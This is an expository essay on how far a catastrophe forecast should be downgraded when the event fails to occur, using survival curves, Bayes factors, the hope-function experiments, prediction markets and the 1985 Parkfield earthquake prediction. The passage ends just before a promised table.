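# How much a predicted catastrophe's failure to occur should count against the forecast

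## What a quiet period says about a forecast

A forecast of catastrophe is a claim that a disaster, such as a war, a famine, an earthquake or a financial collapse, will happen or probably will. Nobody can test most of these forecasts by experiment, so observers wait. If the disaster comes, the result is fairly easy to interpret. If a quiet period follows instead, observers must decide how far to lower their confidence in the forecast. Statisticians treat this as a problem of updating, which means revising a probability in light of evidence, in this case the fact that the disaster has not happened yet.

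How much a quiet period should lower confidence in a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster said about timing. Suppose one person says a disaster is 90% likely within ten years, and another says only that the disaster is coming. If ten years pass without it, the first forecast looks refuted, but the second person can repeat theirs with as much justification as before because it had no time limit.

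### Forecasts as curves

When a forecaster names a year such as 2040, the date is usually shorthand for the actual forecast, which spreads probability over many years. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, set out this view for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which has to predict when rivers will flood. Their forecast is a curve that gives, for every hour ahead, the probability that the flood will have begun by then. A phrase like "likely 6 to 9 hours from now" summarises the curve for people who do not want to read a graph.

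Two quantities describe such a curve. The survival probability, S(t), is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the event not having happened by time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that the event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate fixes how fast the survival probability drops:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx)

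If the hazard is a constant 2% a year, the probability of ten years passing without the event, S(10), is about 0.82, so one should expect a quiet decade. The forecast window is the period in which the forecaster says the event will happen, and the deadline is the end of that period.

How much a quiet period should change a forecast depends on how the probability was spread over the forecast window, which the total probability doesn't show. *Decay Functions*, a blog post on automated forecasting, gives the example of talks over the limit on US government borrowing, where neither side wants to give way early. The post puts perhaps 10% of the probability of a deal in the first eleven months, 35% in the two weeks before the last day, and 55% on the last day itself, so eleven months without a deal should barely change the forecast. A ceasefire, by contrast, is most likely to break in its first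 days or weeks. The post starts with a 40% chance of collapse within a year and suggests that six peaceful months might cut it to 10% or lower. A cut to 10% assumes that about five sixths of the original risk fell in the first six months. That is a strong assumption, and a forecaster who doubts it should lower the estimate less.

At the extreme, a forecaster may predict that an event will happen on a single day. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes questions about whether something will happen *by* a date from those about whether it will happen *on* a date, such as who will win a scheduled election. For a scheduled event, S(t) stays at 1 until the day arrives, so the quiet period beforehand has no bearing on the answer.

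Taggart and colleagues prove that nobody can properly score a forecast of the *average* time to an event until the event happens. Suppose two forecasts give the same probabilities for the next ten years, but one puts its remaining probability in year 11 and the other puts it in year 100. Their averages are far apart, yet ten years without the event would give an observer no reason to prefer either forecast. Observers can score the median, the time by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, if it falls within those ten years, because the part of the curve they can check is enough to determine it. The same is true of other percentiles.

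### The updating rule

Let H1 be the hypothesis that a forecast is sound and H0 some rival view. Each has a prior, the probability that an observer gives it before taking the evidence into account, and a posterior, the probability afterwards. The evidence is "no event by time t". The probability of that evidence on each hypothesis is, by definition, its survival probability. Bayes' theorem then gives:

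posterior odds = prior odds × S1(t) / S0(t)

The fraction on the right is a Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kass and Raftery (1995) stress in *Bayes Factors*, the standard review of the subject, that the factor does not depend on an observer's prior odds. Two people can therefore agree on how much a quiet decade counts against a forecast and still disagree about how likely the forecast is to be right.

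Three hypothetical forecasters give a disaster a 90%, a 10% and a 1% chance of happening within ten years. Each spreads that probability evenly across the years. For the 90% forecaster, the probability that the disaster has not yet happened falls by nine percentage points a year and reaches 10% at the deadline.

| Chance given to the disaster within ten years | S(5) | S(10) | Odds lost to the 1% forecaster after five quiet years | Odds lost after ten quiet years |
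|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.8 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.05 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.99 | – | – |

Ten quiet years are about 10 times as probable under the 1% forecast as under the 90% forecast, but only about 1.1 times as probable as under the 10% forecast. An observer who began by giving all three forecasts equal credence would end with about 5% on the 90% forecast, 45% on the 10% forecast and 50% on the 1% forecast. On the verbal scale that Kass and Raftery adapt from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 3.2 and 10 is "substantial" evidence and anything below 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", though these labels are rough. If the 10% and 1% forecasts were renewed every decade, it would take about 24 quiet decades in a row for the evidence to favor the 1% forecast by 10 to 1.

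The five-year column is perhaps the more surprising one. Halfway through the window, even the 90% forecaster has lost by only 1.8 to 1. Most of the loss comes late. In the tenth year alone, the survival probability falls from 0.19 to 0.10 and the loss grows from about 5 to 1 to about 10 to 1. This happens because an even spread implies a rising hazard rate. The chance of disaster is 9% in the first year, but 47% in the tenth if the first nine have been quiet. With a constant hazard, S(5) would be 0.32 and the loss after five years would be 3.1 to 1. "90% within ten years" is compatible with both, so a critic who wants to count the first five years against the forecast has to ask which one the forecaster meant.

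Prior odds still affect the conclusion. Someone who favoured the 90% forecast over the 1% forecast by 50 to 1 before the quiet decade would still favour it by about 5 to 1 afterwards. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), a history of the method, makes the corresponding point that the longer the prior odds against a phenomenon, the larger the Bayes factor one may reasonably demand before accepting it.

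The rule always needs a rival forecast for comparison. After ten quiet years, the evidence favours a rival who had put the disaster at 80% over the 90% forecaster by only 2 to 1, because both expected it to happen. Often the natural rival is a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind happen, estimated from a set of past cases (the reference class) without the forecaster's special theory. For example, Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Covid-19 Variants* looked at how often, and how quickly, health authorities had upgraded a coronavirus variant from monitoring to the more serious list. This gave a 14% chance of an upgrade within 44 days, or a survival probability of 0.86, before anyone had studied the new variant's biology. Upgraded variants had spent an average of 37 days under monitoring, compared with 119 for variants that the authorities later dropped, so each quiet day was slight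 further evidence that the new variant was harmless. The timing estimate rested on only four past values, and base rates for catastrophes are often no better supported.

Leaving out the cases where nothing happened can make a worse forecaster look better, as a simulation by Taggart and colleagues shows. They generated failure times for 10,000 imaginary products and compared invented forecasters. One used all the available information correctly. Another had the same information but predicted failures too early. When the researchers scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of them, the pessimist did better, with an average penalty of 0.237 against 0.315. When they used a score that also counts the products still working, up to a horizon of six months, the pessimist did worse, with 0.275 against 0.232. People make the same mistake when they remember the disasters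 that someone foresaw and forget the predicted ones that never came.

In one of that paper's scores, a forecaster's penalty in a quiet case is the negative logarithm of S(t). For the quiet decade, the penalty is 2.30 for the 90% forecaster and 0.01 for the 1% forecaster. The difference, 2.29, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, 9.9.

### Predictions without a deadline

The person who said only that the disaster is coming has made an open-ended prediction, with no deadline and no stated probability by any date. Such a prediction doesn't specify S(t). It is compatible with any survival curve, including one that stays near 1 for a century, so the fraction has no numerator and no quiet period can count against the prediction.

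In November 2010 a group of economists, academics and fund managers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to oppose its programme of buying bonds to hold down interest rates. Their letter, published as Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, warned that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" but gave no date or probability. Four years later inflation was still muted, yet all the signatories who commented for Bloomberg's *Fed critics say 10 letter warning inflation still right* (2014) stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson referred reporters to an earlier post of his: "Note that word 'risk.' And note the absence of a date." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters "never give a number and a date", then predicted that core inflation would pass 2%, though he could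 not say when.

Ferguson's defence is logically sound, because four quiet years did not contradict the letter. The Belfer Center's *Fighting last inflation war* nonetheless calls the letter obviously mistaken, and a reader can reach that verdict by supplying the missing estimate of when the harm was likely to occur. People who write an urgent letter about a policy now under way presumably expect the harm within a few years, and on that reading the quiet years count against the forecast. But that timing is the critic's assumption, and the signatories never agreed to it.

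A prediction without a probability curve also earns no credit when the event eventually occurs, because to earn credit the forecaster must have given the event a higher probability over that period than a rival did. Reis's *The Burst of High Inflation in 2021–22* dates the fast rise in inflation in most advanced Western economies from the middle of 2021. Holtz-Eakin's statement that inflation would one day pass 2% was then true, but it gave no probability for that period. The inflation of 2021 therefore can't count in the letter's favor if the quiet years from 2010 to 2014 couldn't count against it.

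In *Science* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argues that a theory is scientific only if it forbids some possible observations, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky. His example is Einstein's claim that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted. He contrasts this with astrologers, who practise "a typical soothsayer's trick" by predicting so vaguely that their predictions can hardly fail. Forecasts with probabilities need a slightly looser standard, because a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 90% chance of occurring within ten years also allows a 10% chance that it won't, so a quiet decade doesn't contradict the forecast. A prediction is therefore falsifiable if it rules out, or makes very improbable, some observation that could be made. By that test, "90% within ten years" is fairly falsifiable, "10% within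 ten years" is hardly falsifiable from a single decade, and "some day" is not falsifiable at all.

Forecasters can also benefit from being vague. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who has spent decades scoring political experts, describes pundits who seem to make bold predictions but only offer a vivid scenario, with no conditions, time frame or likelihood attached. He concedes that this is rational for someone who wants to keep a following while commenting on a surprising world, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to learn from the record. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists imprecise wording as one reason old forecasts can be difficult or impossible to judge.

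### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory ties what a forecaster may gain from the event to what the forecaster must lose from its absence. Read the Sequences' *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the law that its title names. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible observation, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, equals the prior. So if a disaster would raise your confidence in a theory, its absence must lower it. The essay's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on their trials in 1631. The judges treated an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. A forecaster who counts calm as evidence of a coming disaster makes the same mistake,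 unless he also counts signs of trouble as evidence against it.

The law fixes the sizes of the two changes as well as their directions. Suppose an observer gives equal credence to the 10% forecaster and the 1% forecaster, and so puts the chance of disaster within the decade at 5.5%. If the disaster occurs, the observer's credence in the 10% forecast rises from 50% to 91%. If it does not, that credence falls to 47.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel exactly. An observer can therefore reasonably change their mind a great deal after a disaster and very little after a quiet decade, though the quiet decade should still slightly lower their credence in the 10% forecast.

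A forecast can drift downwards with no news and still obey the law that today's forecast must equal the expected future forecast. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* explains that the passage of time is itself evidence. In mid-2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that the Russian and Ukrainian presidents would meet for peace talks before 2023. With a constant hazard, three months without a meeting should lower that to about 11%. But there was also an 11% chance that they would meet in those three months, which would have raised the forecast to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to 20%, so the forecaster had no reason to lower the forecast in advance.

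*Absence of Evidence* applies the Bayesian definition, on which an observation is evidence against a hypothesis whenever it is less likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. By that standard, a quiet period counts somewhat against even the 10% forecaster. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* discusses a stricter view, on which absence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. He objects that scientists who study the deep past argue from missing evidence even where they had little hope of finding any. Bayesian arithmetic partly answers this objection, because missing evidence still counts a little when the expectation of finding it was low. Brewer proposes that a missing observation is useful because it gives researchers a starting point for examining the auxiliary hypotheses, the side assumptions that connect a theory to what they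 should see. This is good advice for failed forecasts, which usually depend on an assumption about timing.

### Event, theory and forecaster

A quiet period can lower belief that the event will ever happen, belief in the theory behind the forecast, and trust in the forecaster. People often treat these as one judgment, but they can change by very different amounts.

A quiet decade may hardly change the belief that the event will happen eventually. The forecaster who put 90% on it happening within the decade left 10% for "later" and "never" combined. Without knowing how that 10% is split, nobody can work out what the quiet decade implies for the eleventh year. Four years of low inflation after the letter to Bernanke were a poor reason to think that high inflation would never return.

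The quiet period could count more heavily against the theory, because the signatories had a mechanism in mind, in which central bank purchases push up prices, and a mechanism usually implies something about speed. When Bloomberg called, some of them defended the theory by revising a side assumption. Richard Bove, a bank analyst, argued that most of the new money had never reached the economy. That reply can be checked against figures on lending and bank reserves, and an observer should keep some credence in Bove's version of the theory until someone has done so. James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street rather than at the checkout counter. His version keeps its credence by changing what counts as the event after the result is known, which gives up the prediction that most readers took the letter to make. Popper warned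 that such a rescue is always possible and always lowers the theory's scientific standing.

Trust in a forecaster depends on the whole record. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten, while those of an overconfident forecaster might fail half the time. A single miss is therefore five times as likely if the forecaster is overconfident, and two independent misses are 25 times as likely. The forecasting tournaments that Tetlock describes rest on this reasoning, and they require every entrant to attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames. If a forecaster draws five predictions from one mistaken theory and all five fail, the misses are not independent. They are closer to one error than to five, and should reduce trust in that person's general judgement by much less than the number of failures suggests.

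## Waiting for a bus that may not come

Forecasters have to revise their forecasts before the deadline arrives. Each month without the event can make it less likely to happen by the deadline but more likely to happen in the next month, and few people work this out unaided. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied the effect with two everyday problems in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*.

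In the desk problem, you are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts your letters in the desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one after another and find nothing.

In the bus problem, you are a tourist waiting at a stop with no timetable at 11:30 p.m. Buses in this city run punctually every half hour, but only 60% of the routes operate this late. If yours does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute slots before midnight, when you will give up. The forecast that a bus will come therefore has a half-hour window, a midnight deadline and a total probability of 60%.

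### Two chances that move apart

Let L0 be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already found empty. If the letter is in the desk, the probability of i empty drawers in a row is (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, empty drawers are certain. These are the survival probabilities of the two hypotheses, so the updating rule multiplies the odds that the letter is in the desk by (n − i)/n. Turned back into a probability, the result is

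L_i = L0(n − i) / (n − i·L0)

The letter is equally likely to be in any of the n − i drawers that remain, so dividing by n − i gives the chance that it is in the next one:

N_i = L0 / (n − i·L0)

Falk and colleagues call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. For the desk they give the following values.

| Drawers found empty | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
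|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The missing item is equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers in a desk and two of them outside it. Each place starts with a 10% chance. When one drawer turns out to be empty, its 10% is divided equally among the nine remaining places, so each now has an 11.1% chance. The chance for the next drawer has risen, but so has the chance for each place outside the desk, and the chance that the item is in the desk at all has fallen from eight in ten to seven in nine. After seven empty drawers, only one of the three remaining places is a drawer, so that chance is down to one in three.

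So a person can consistently doubt a forecast more and be more alert to it tomorrow. The geneticist Raphael Falk told the researchers about a morning when his dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. Falk was inspecting fruit flies, which he had to put to sleep a bottle at a time, and an interruption would let them wake and escape. By half past ten, he was right both to think the call less likely to come at all and to be more nervous about starting each new bottle.

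The same holds for a disaster. In a novel by Graham Greene, Doctor Fischer invites six guests to pull six Christmas crackers. He tells them that five hold cheques and the sixth holds a bomb, though the bomb may be a hoax. Suppose the chance that it is real is 50%. After five safe crackers that chance has fallen to 14%, but the risk from the next cracker has risen from 8% to 14%. The last guest therefore has more reason than the first both to suspect a hoax and to be afraid. Before the game starts, however, every position carries the same risk of 1 in 12, because a later guest faces the higher risk only if no earlier guest has found the bomb. So one guest, Mrs Montgomery, gains nothing by pushing to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again.

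A forecaster who gives a disaster a 90% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly, is like someone searching ten drawers for something that is probably in one of them. After nine quiet years, the chance of disaster in the next year has risen from 9% to 47%, while the chance that it will happen before the deadline has fallen from 90% to 47%. A believer who points to the rise and a critic who points to the fall are describing the same forecast.

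The chance of finding the letter on the next try rises because the search uses up the places where it could be. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. Seven failures then lower the chance that the letter is in the desk only to 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next try falls from 10% to 7.6%. Similarly, if a company's buses arrive at random, averaging one every half hour, a long wait does not make the next bus more likely to come soon. If a disaster has a constant hazard and it is uncertain whether the danger exists, a quiet period lowers both the probability that the danger is real and the probability that the disaster will happen soon. Someone who argues that the danger is growing more urgent because nothing has happened needs a reason to think that the event is becoming due.

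In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, and the busts are smashed until the last one yields it. If Holmes is certain from the start (L0 = 1), the first formula still gives 1 after each of the first five empty busts, while the chance that the next bust holds the pearl rises from 1/6 to 1/5 and so on up to 1. A critic whom Falk and colleagues cite thought a scientist would have started with perhaps a 50% chance that Holmes was right, which five empty busts would have cut to 14%, as with the bomb. If the sixth bust had also been empty, the formula with L0 = 1 would have given zero divided by zero, because someone who is certain that an event will come within the window has left no probability for the case where it does not.

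### What students answered

Falk and colleagues gave the problems to 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last years of high school. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about the bus. One question was about the long-term chance and the other about the short-term chance. One asked for numbers, and the other asked only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

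Thirty-five students had the long-term chance falling and 27 had the short-term chance rising, but only 12 got both directions right. None produced a correct set of figures. In about two thirds of the answers, 81 out of 122, the student had held one of the two chances constant. The two versions of this error lead to very different conclusions:

| After seven empty drawers | Letter in the desk | Letter in the last drawer |
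|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 33% |
| Overall chance held at 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance per drawer held at 10% | 10% | 10% |

One student who held the overall chance constant wrote that it was 80%, "and that's it!" Another compared the drawers to a lottery, where earlier tickets make no difference to the next one. The researchers suggest that these students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, and they may have misapplied what they learned about independent events such as coin tosses. The drawers are not independent, because finding one empty rules out a place where the letter could have been.

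People make similar errors when they judge forecasts. A believer who holds the overall chance constant is as confident at the end of the window as at the start. Critics lower the overall chance too much if they hold the chance for each period constant, because the chance for each remaining period should rise as earlier ones pass without the catastrophe.

Rewording the desk problem helped considerably. In the revised version, the assistant always puts the letter in one of ten drawers, but two are locked and can't be searched. The arithmetic is the same, but the solver only has to count. After four drawers turn out to be empty, four of the remaining six can still be searched. Of 54 new students, 18 answered correctly. In a second survey of 109 students, 44% got the long-term chance right and 67% the short-term chance. None of these 163 students solved the bus problem they were given next.

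The researchers explain this by pointing out that, to treat the bus like the ten drawers, a student would have to imagine a bus that is certain to come by twenty past twelve and a tourist who leaves at midnight whether or not it has come. The 40% chance of no bus would then become a 40% chance of a bus after midnight. Whether the bus would come later or never makes no difference to the probabilities for someone who stops watching at midnight, but nothing in the story suggests this.

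In *Waiting for the bus*, Teigen and Keren (2007) found that people had similar trouble with an easier question. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and runs more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Most of the students surveyed put his chance of still catching it at 10% or 90%. The correct answer is 50%, because his wait rules out the 80% of days when the bus is neither early nor that late, and the two remaining cases are equally likely. People at a real bus stop may do better than people filling in a form, but a forecaster who has to write down a number is in much the same position as the students.

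### Lowering a forecast as its deadline nears

The hope function assumes equal slots, but it extends easily to forecasts of any shape. Let P be the total probability of the event by the deadline, and let F be the share of P that the forecaster had assigned to the time that has now passed. If nothing has happened, the probability for the rest of the window is

P(1 − F) / (1 − P·F)

Setting F = i/n gives the long-term hope function again. The blog post *Adjusting probabilities for the passage of time, using Squiggle* works through several such rules in a programming language for probabilities, starting from a 90% chance within a year. The table applies four rules to that forecast. The late-loaded rule, which takes its shape from the debt-limit talks in *Decay Functions*, puts a tenth of the probability in the first eleven months and the rest in the twelfth.

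| Quiet months | Even spread | Constant hazard | Late-loaded | Straight-line subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 87% | 82% | 90% | 68% |
| 6 | 82% | 68% | 89% | 45% |
| 9 | 69% | 44% | 89% | 23% |
| 11 | 43% | 17% | 89% | 8% |

The first three columns differ because the forecasters assigned different probabilities to the early months. Under a constant hazard, the risk is about 17% in every month, but because the event can happen only once, most of the total probability falls in the early months. Six quiet months therefore rule out about three quarters of the forecast's probability, compared with exactly half under an even spread and about a twentieth under the late-loaded forecast. As quiet months pass, the risk for the next month stays at 17% under the constant hazard, climbs from 7.5% to 43% under the even spread, and jumps from below 1% to 89% when the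 late-loaded forecast enters its last month.

The last column shows a tempting mistake. *Decay Functions* describes a forecasting program that handles constant hazards by subtracting a quarter of the original probability once a quarter of the window has passed. The students who took off ten percentage points for every empty drawer made the same error. The error is small for unlikely events but large for likely ones. Halfway through the window, a 10% forecast should fall to 5.3% with an even spread or 5.1% with a constant hazard, and subtraction gives 5%. A 90% forecast should fall to 82% or 68%, but subtraction gives 45%.

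All these rules take the original forecast as given. Often the forecaster does not know the hazard rate, and then a quiet period both uses up part of the window and is evidence that the hazard was lower than the forecaster thought. A common tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. *Adjusting probabilities for the passage of time, using Squiggle* applies it to a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about whether the Venezuelan authorities would detain the opposition leader Juan Guaidó before 2021. They had last arrested him in January 2019, a year before the question opened. After those twelve quiet months, the post's formula gives a 59% chance that they would detain him before 2021. The estimate falls to 42% after three more quiet months, 26% after six and 12% after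 nine. A constant hazard from the same starting point would give 49%, 36% and 20%.

The opening figure of 59% is too high even by Laplace's rule, because it applies the current monthly rate to all twelve months ahead, although each further quiet month would lower that rate. Lowering the rate after each quiet month gives 48%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) sets out a deeper problem, which is that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. The way we divide up the calendar should not affect the probability of an arrest, but under Laplace's rule it does. If the quiet year before the question opened is one trial, the chance of an arrest in the next year is 33%. If it is twelve trials, the chance is 48%, and as the trials get shorter the answer approaches 50%.

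Sevilla and Erdil recommend the limiting value. After a quiet period of length T, the probability that the next period of length t will also be quiet is 1/(1 + t/T). The Guaidó forecast would then start at 50% and fall to 37.5%, 25% and 12.5% after three, six and nine months. This is a straight line, but here the extra fall is justified because the forecaster is learning about the hazard as well as running out of time. The rule also implies that the longer the quiet has lasted, the longer it will probably continue, which matters for the Parkfield earthquakes. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, because it treats the event as if it had already happened once. *Measure is unceasing* (2023) describes a plan to test Laplace's rule on 206 mathematical conjectures, using only each conjecture's age. The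 test needed several more years before it could produce a result.

### How crowds and markets do it

The crowd on Good Judgment Open lowered its Guaidó forecast more slowly than Laplace's rule would, and in jumps. This may be partly because of how such sites reward their users. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that some scoring systems favour people who enter the crowd's average on as many questions as possible. Those people seldom return to update, so their old entries keep the average from moving. *Pavel Atanasov writes* (2021) reproduces the summary of a study of more than 400,000 predictions on geopolitical questions, in which the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones tended to make rare, large changes or repeat their first judgment. Lowering a forecast by a point or two every week because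 nothing has happened is the kind of frequent, small change that the study associates with accuracy.

Forecasts of events with no fixed date also tend to be too high. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) compared Metaculus questions about scheduled events, such as election results, with questions about events that could happen on any day, using only questions whose deadlines had passed. When forecasters gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if it was scheduled and 17.1% of the time if it was not. The gap was wider at higher probabilities. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the event had a fixed date and 79% if it did not.

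Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to impatience. Metaculus awards points as soon as an event occurs, while a forecaster who was right to expect nothing must wait for the deadline, so anyone who prefers early rewards has an incentive to exaggerate the event's probability. This probably explains some of the gap, but explaining all of it would take a great deal of impatience. By their formula, a forecaster who believes 70% would report 79% only if they valued points awarded when the event happens about 60% more than points awarded at the deadline, and the median forecast looked only 118 days ahead. Forecasters who were slow to lower their numbers would also end up too high on these questions. Hoga and Lehmann argue against a mental bias by noting that forecasts run too low when the question asks whether something will *not* happen, but slow updating predicts that too. A better argument for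 their view is that the gap remained when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question. Slow updating could account for that only if newcomers were copying a crowd whose average was already out of date.

Traders with money at stake seem to adjust more closely for the time remaining. On Polymarket, a betting site, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if something occurs by a given date, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, report prices for a US strike on Iran by 28 February 2026. The contract traded near 60% on 30 January, at 20% on 21 February and at 7% on the day before the deadline. A constant hazard implied by the first price would have given about 22% and 6% on the later dates. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) uses this kind of expected decline as a baseline for detecting insider trading, since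 a price that stays above it may reflect inside information.

The strike came on 28 February. The price of the February contract had been low largely because little time was left. Traders still expected an attack, and on 21 February the contract for a strike by the end of the year stood at 75%. Anyone who took the falling February price as a sign that the danger was passing would have confused the chance of a strike before one deadline with the chance of a strike at all.

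Fan and colleagues took 282 such sets of contracts, each covering one event with several deadlines, and separated the information in the prices about *whether* the event would happen from the information about *when*. Only about an eighth of the information concerned timing. The market prices were slightly better on timing than a forecast that gave the event the same total probability but a constant daily chance, though the margin was small enough to be due to luck. For events priced below 20%, the market did worse than the constant daily chance. So for wars, strikes and ceasefires, a forecaster without specific knowledge of the timing loses little by assuming a constant hazard. But *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), which fitted constant hazards to several categories of event, found that regulatory decisions fell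 into two groups with different timing, so a single rate matched neither.

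## The Parkfield earthquake forecast of 1985

Some geologists thought that earthquakes recurred at regular intervals on the stretch of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, in a thinly populated part of central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) of the US Geological Survey (USGS) predicted that the next would come before 1993. A federal council of experts endorsed the prediction, USGS notified the governor of California, and the agency and the state each contributed $1 million to install instruments in the area. The next earthquake of that size did not come until September 2004.

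Bakun and Lindh published enough of their calculation for anyone to repeat it. Readers can use it to work out how much the years without the predicted earthquake should have lowered confidence in the model and, separately, confidence that an earthquake would come soon.

### A date from five earthquakes

The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, and averaged 21.9. Bakun and Lindh thought that much the same earthquake kept recurring, and they called it a characteristic earthquake. They had good evidence that the shocks were similar. The main shocks of 1934 and 1966 began at the same point and ruptured the fault in the same direction, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. Seismograms from three continents showed that the shocks of 1922, 1934 and 1966 were equal in strength to within 10 to 20%.

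In the forecasters' explanation, a patch of the fault at Parkfield is stuck while the fault around it creeps, so stress builds up on the patch until it reaches a threshold and the patch slips. If creep loads the patch by 2.8 centimetres a year and an earthquake releases 60 centimetres, the next earthquake should follow about 21 years later.

The 1934 earthquake did not fit this account. The fault had slipped by about the same amount in 1922, 1934 and 1966, but the intervals between those earthquakes were 12 years and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh therefore added that a nearby shock could occasionally set off the earthquake before stress reached the threshold, so their model allowed a Parkfield earthquake to come early but never late. In 1934 a magnitude 5.0 shock had struck 55 hours before the main shock, rupturing towards the place where the main shock then began. The 1966 earthquake came 44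 years after the 1922 one, twice the average interval, so they treated it as back on schedule.

They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out number 5, which was 1934, and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

The seventh earthquake then falls at the beginning of 1988. All five dates lie within about a year and a half of the line, so the 95% confidence interval is only ± 5.2 years, from late 1982 to early 1993.

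The narrow window depends almost entirely on omitting the 1934 earthquake. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives 1983.2 ± 16.6 years, a window that would have stayed open until late 1999. Bakun and Lindh had a physical reason for the omission, but it was weak. They conceded in their notes that they could not say why the trigger had worked only in 1934, and that the early earthquake might be a statistical fluctuation. A magnitude 4.9 shock in September 1975, which they thought similar to the 1934 trigger, had not set off a larger earthquake.

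The interval meant that, if the model was right, the earthquake had a 95% chance of falling inside the window, a 2.5% chance of coming earlier and a 2.5% chance of coming later. People usually quoted this, not quite accurately, as a 95% chance of an earthquake before 1993. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, pointed out that a one-sided limit was more appropriate, since everyone knew by 1985 that the earthquake had not come earlier. The date by which it had a 95% chance of having happened was October 1991, so the 95% forecast had expired more than a year before most people declared it late.

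### Eight quiet years

Parkfield was quiet for the eight years from the start of 1985 to the start of 1993. If the fitted line and its error range were right, the chance of this was about 0.03. The natural alternative is a memoryless process, in which earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, and the hazard is constant. Under that process, the probability of eight quiet years is exp(−8/22), or about 0.70. The Bayes factor is therefore about 23 to 1 against the fitted model. An observer who had given the two hypotheses equal credence in 1985 should have given the fitted model 4% by the start of 1993, and one who had given it 90% should have lowered that to 28%.

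In a note at the end of their paper, however, Bakun and Lindh offered a much weaker forecast. They warned that the 95% interval had "extremely limited" significance because it rested on so few data points and on a doubtful assumption about how errors were distributed. They wrote that a separate analysis gave a 67% chance of the earthquake by the spring of 1993, compared with 31% for a memoryless process. The probability of no earthquake by then was therefore 0.33 under their forecast and 0.69 under the memoryless process, a Bayes factor of only about 2 to 1 against their forecast.

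The years without an earthquake counted heavily against the paper's 95% forecast but hardly at all against its 67% one. The summary and the main text both said that the earthquake should come before 1993, and officials later repeated the 95% figure. A critic can fairly judge the published prediction by that figure. Someone deciding how far to trust Bakun and Lindh as forecasters should give the 67% more weight, because they recorded their doubts before the result was known.

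Confidence in an earthquake coming soon should have fallen much less than confidence in the model. The table adds a middle hypothesis, that the intervals between earthquakes follow a bell curve with a mean of 21.9 years and a standard deviation of 7.2 years. These figures come from all five recorded intervals, including the two on either side of the 1934 earthquake. The observer initially gives each hypothesis the same probability.

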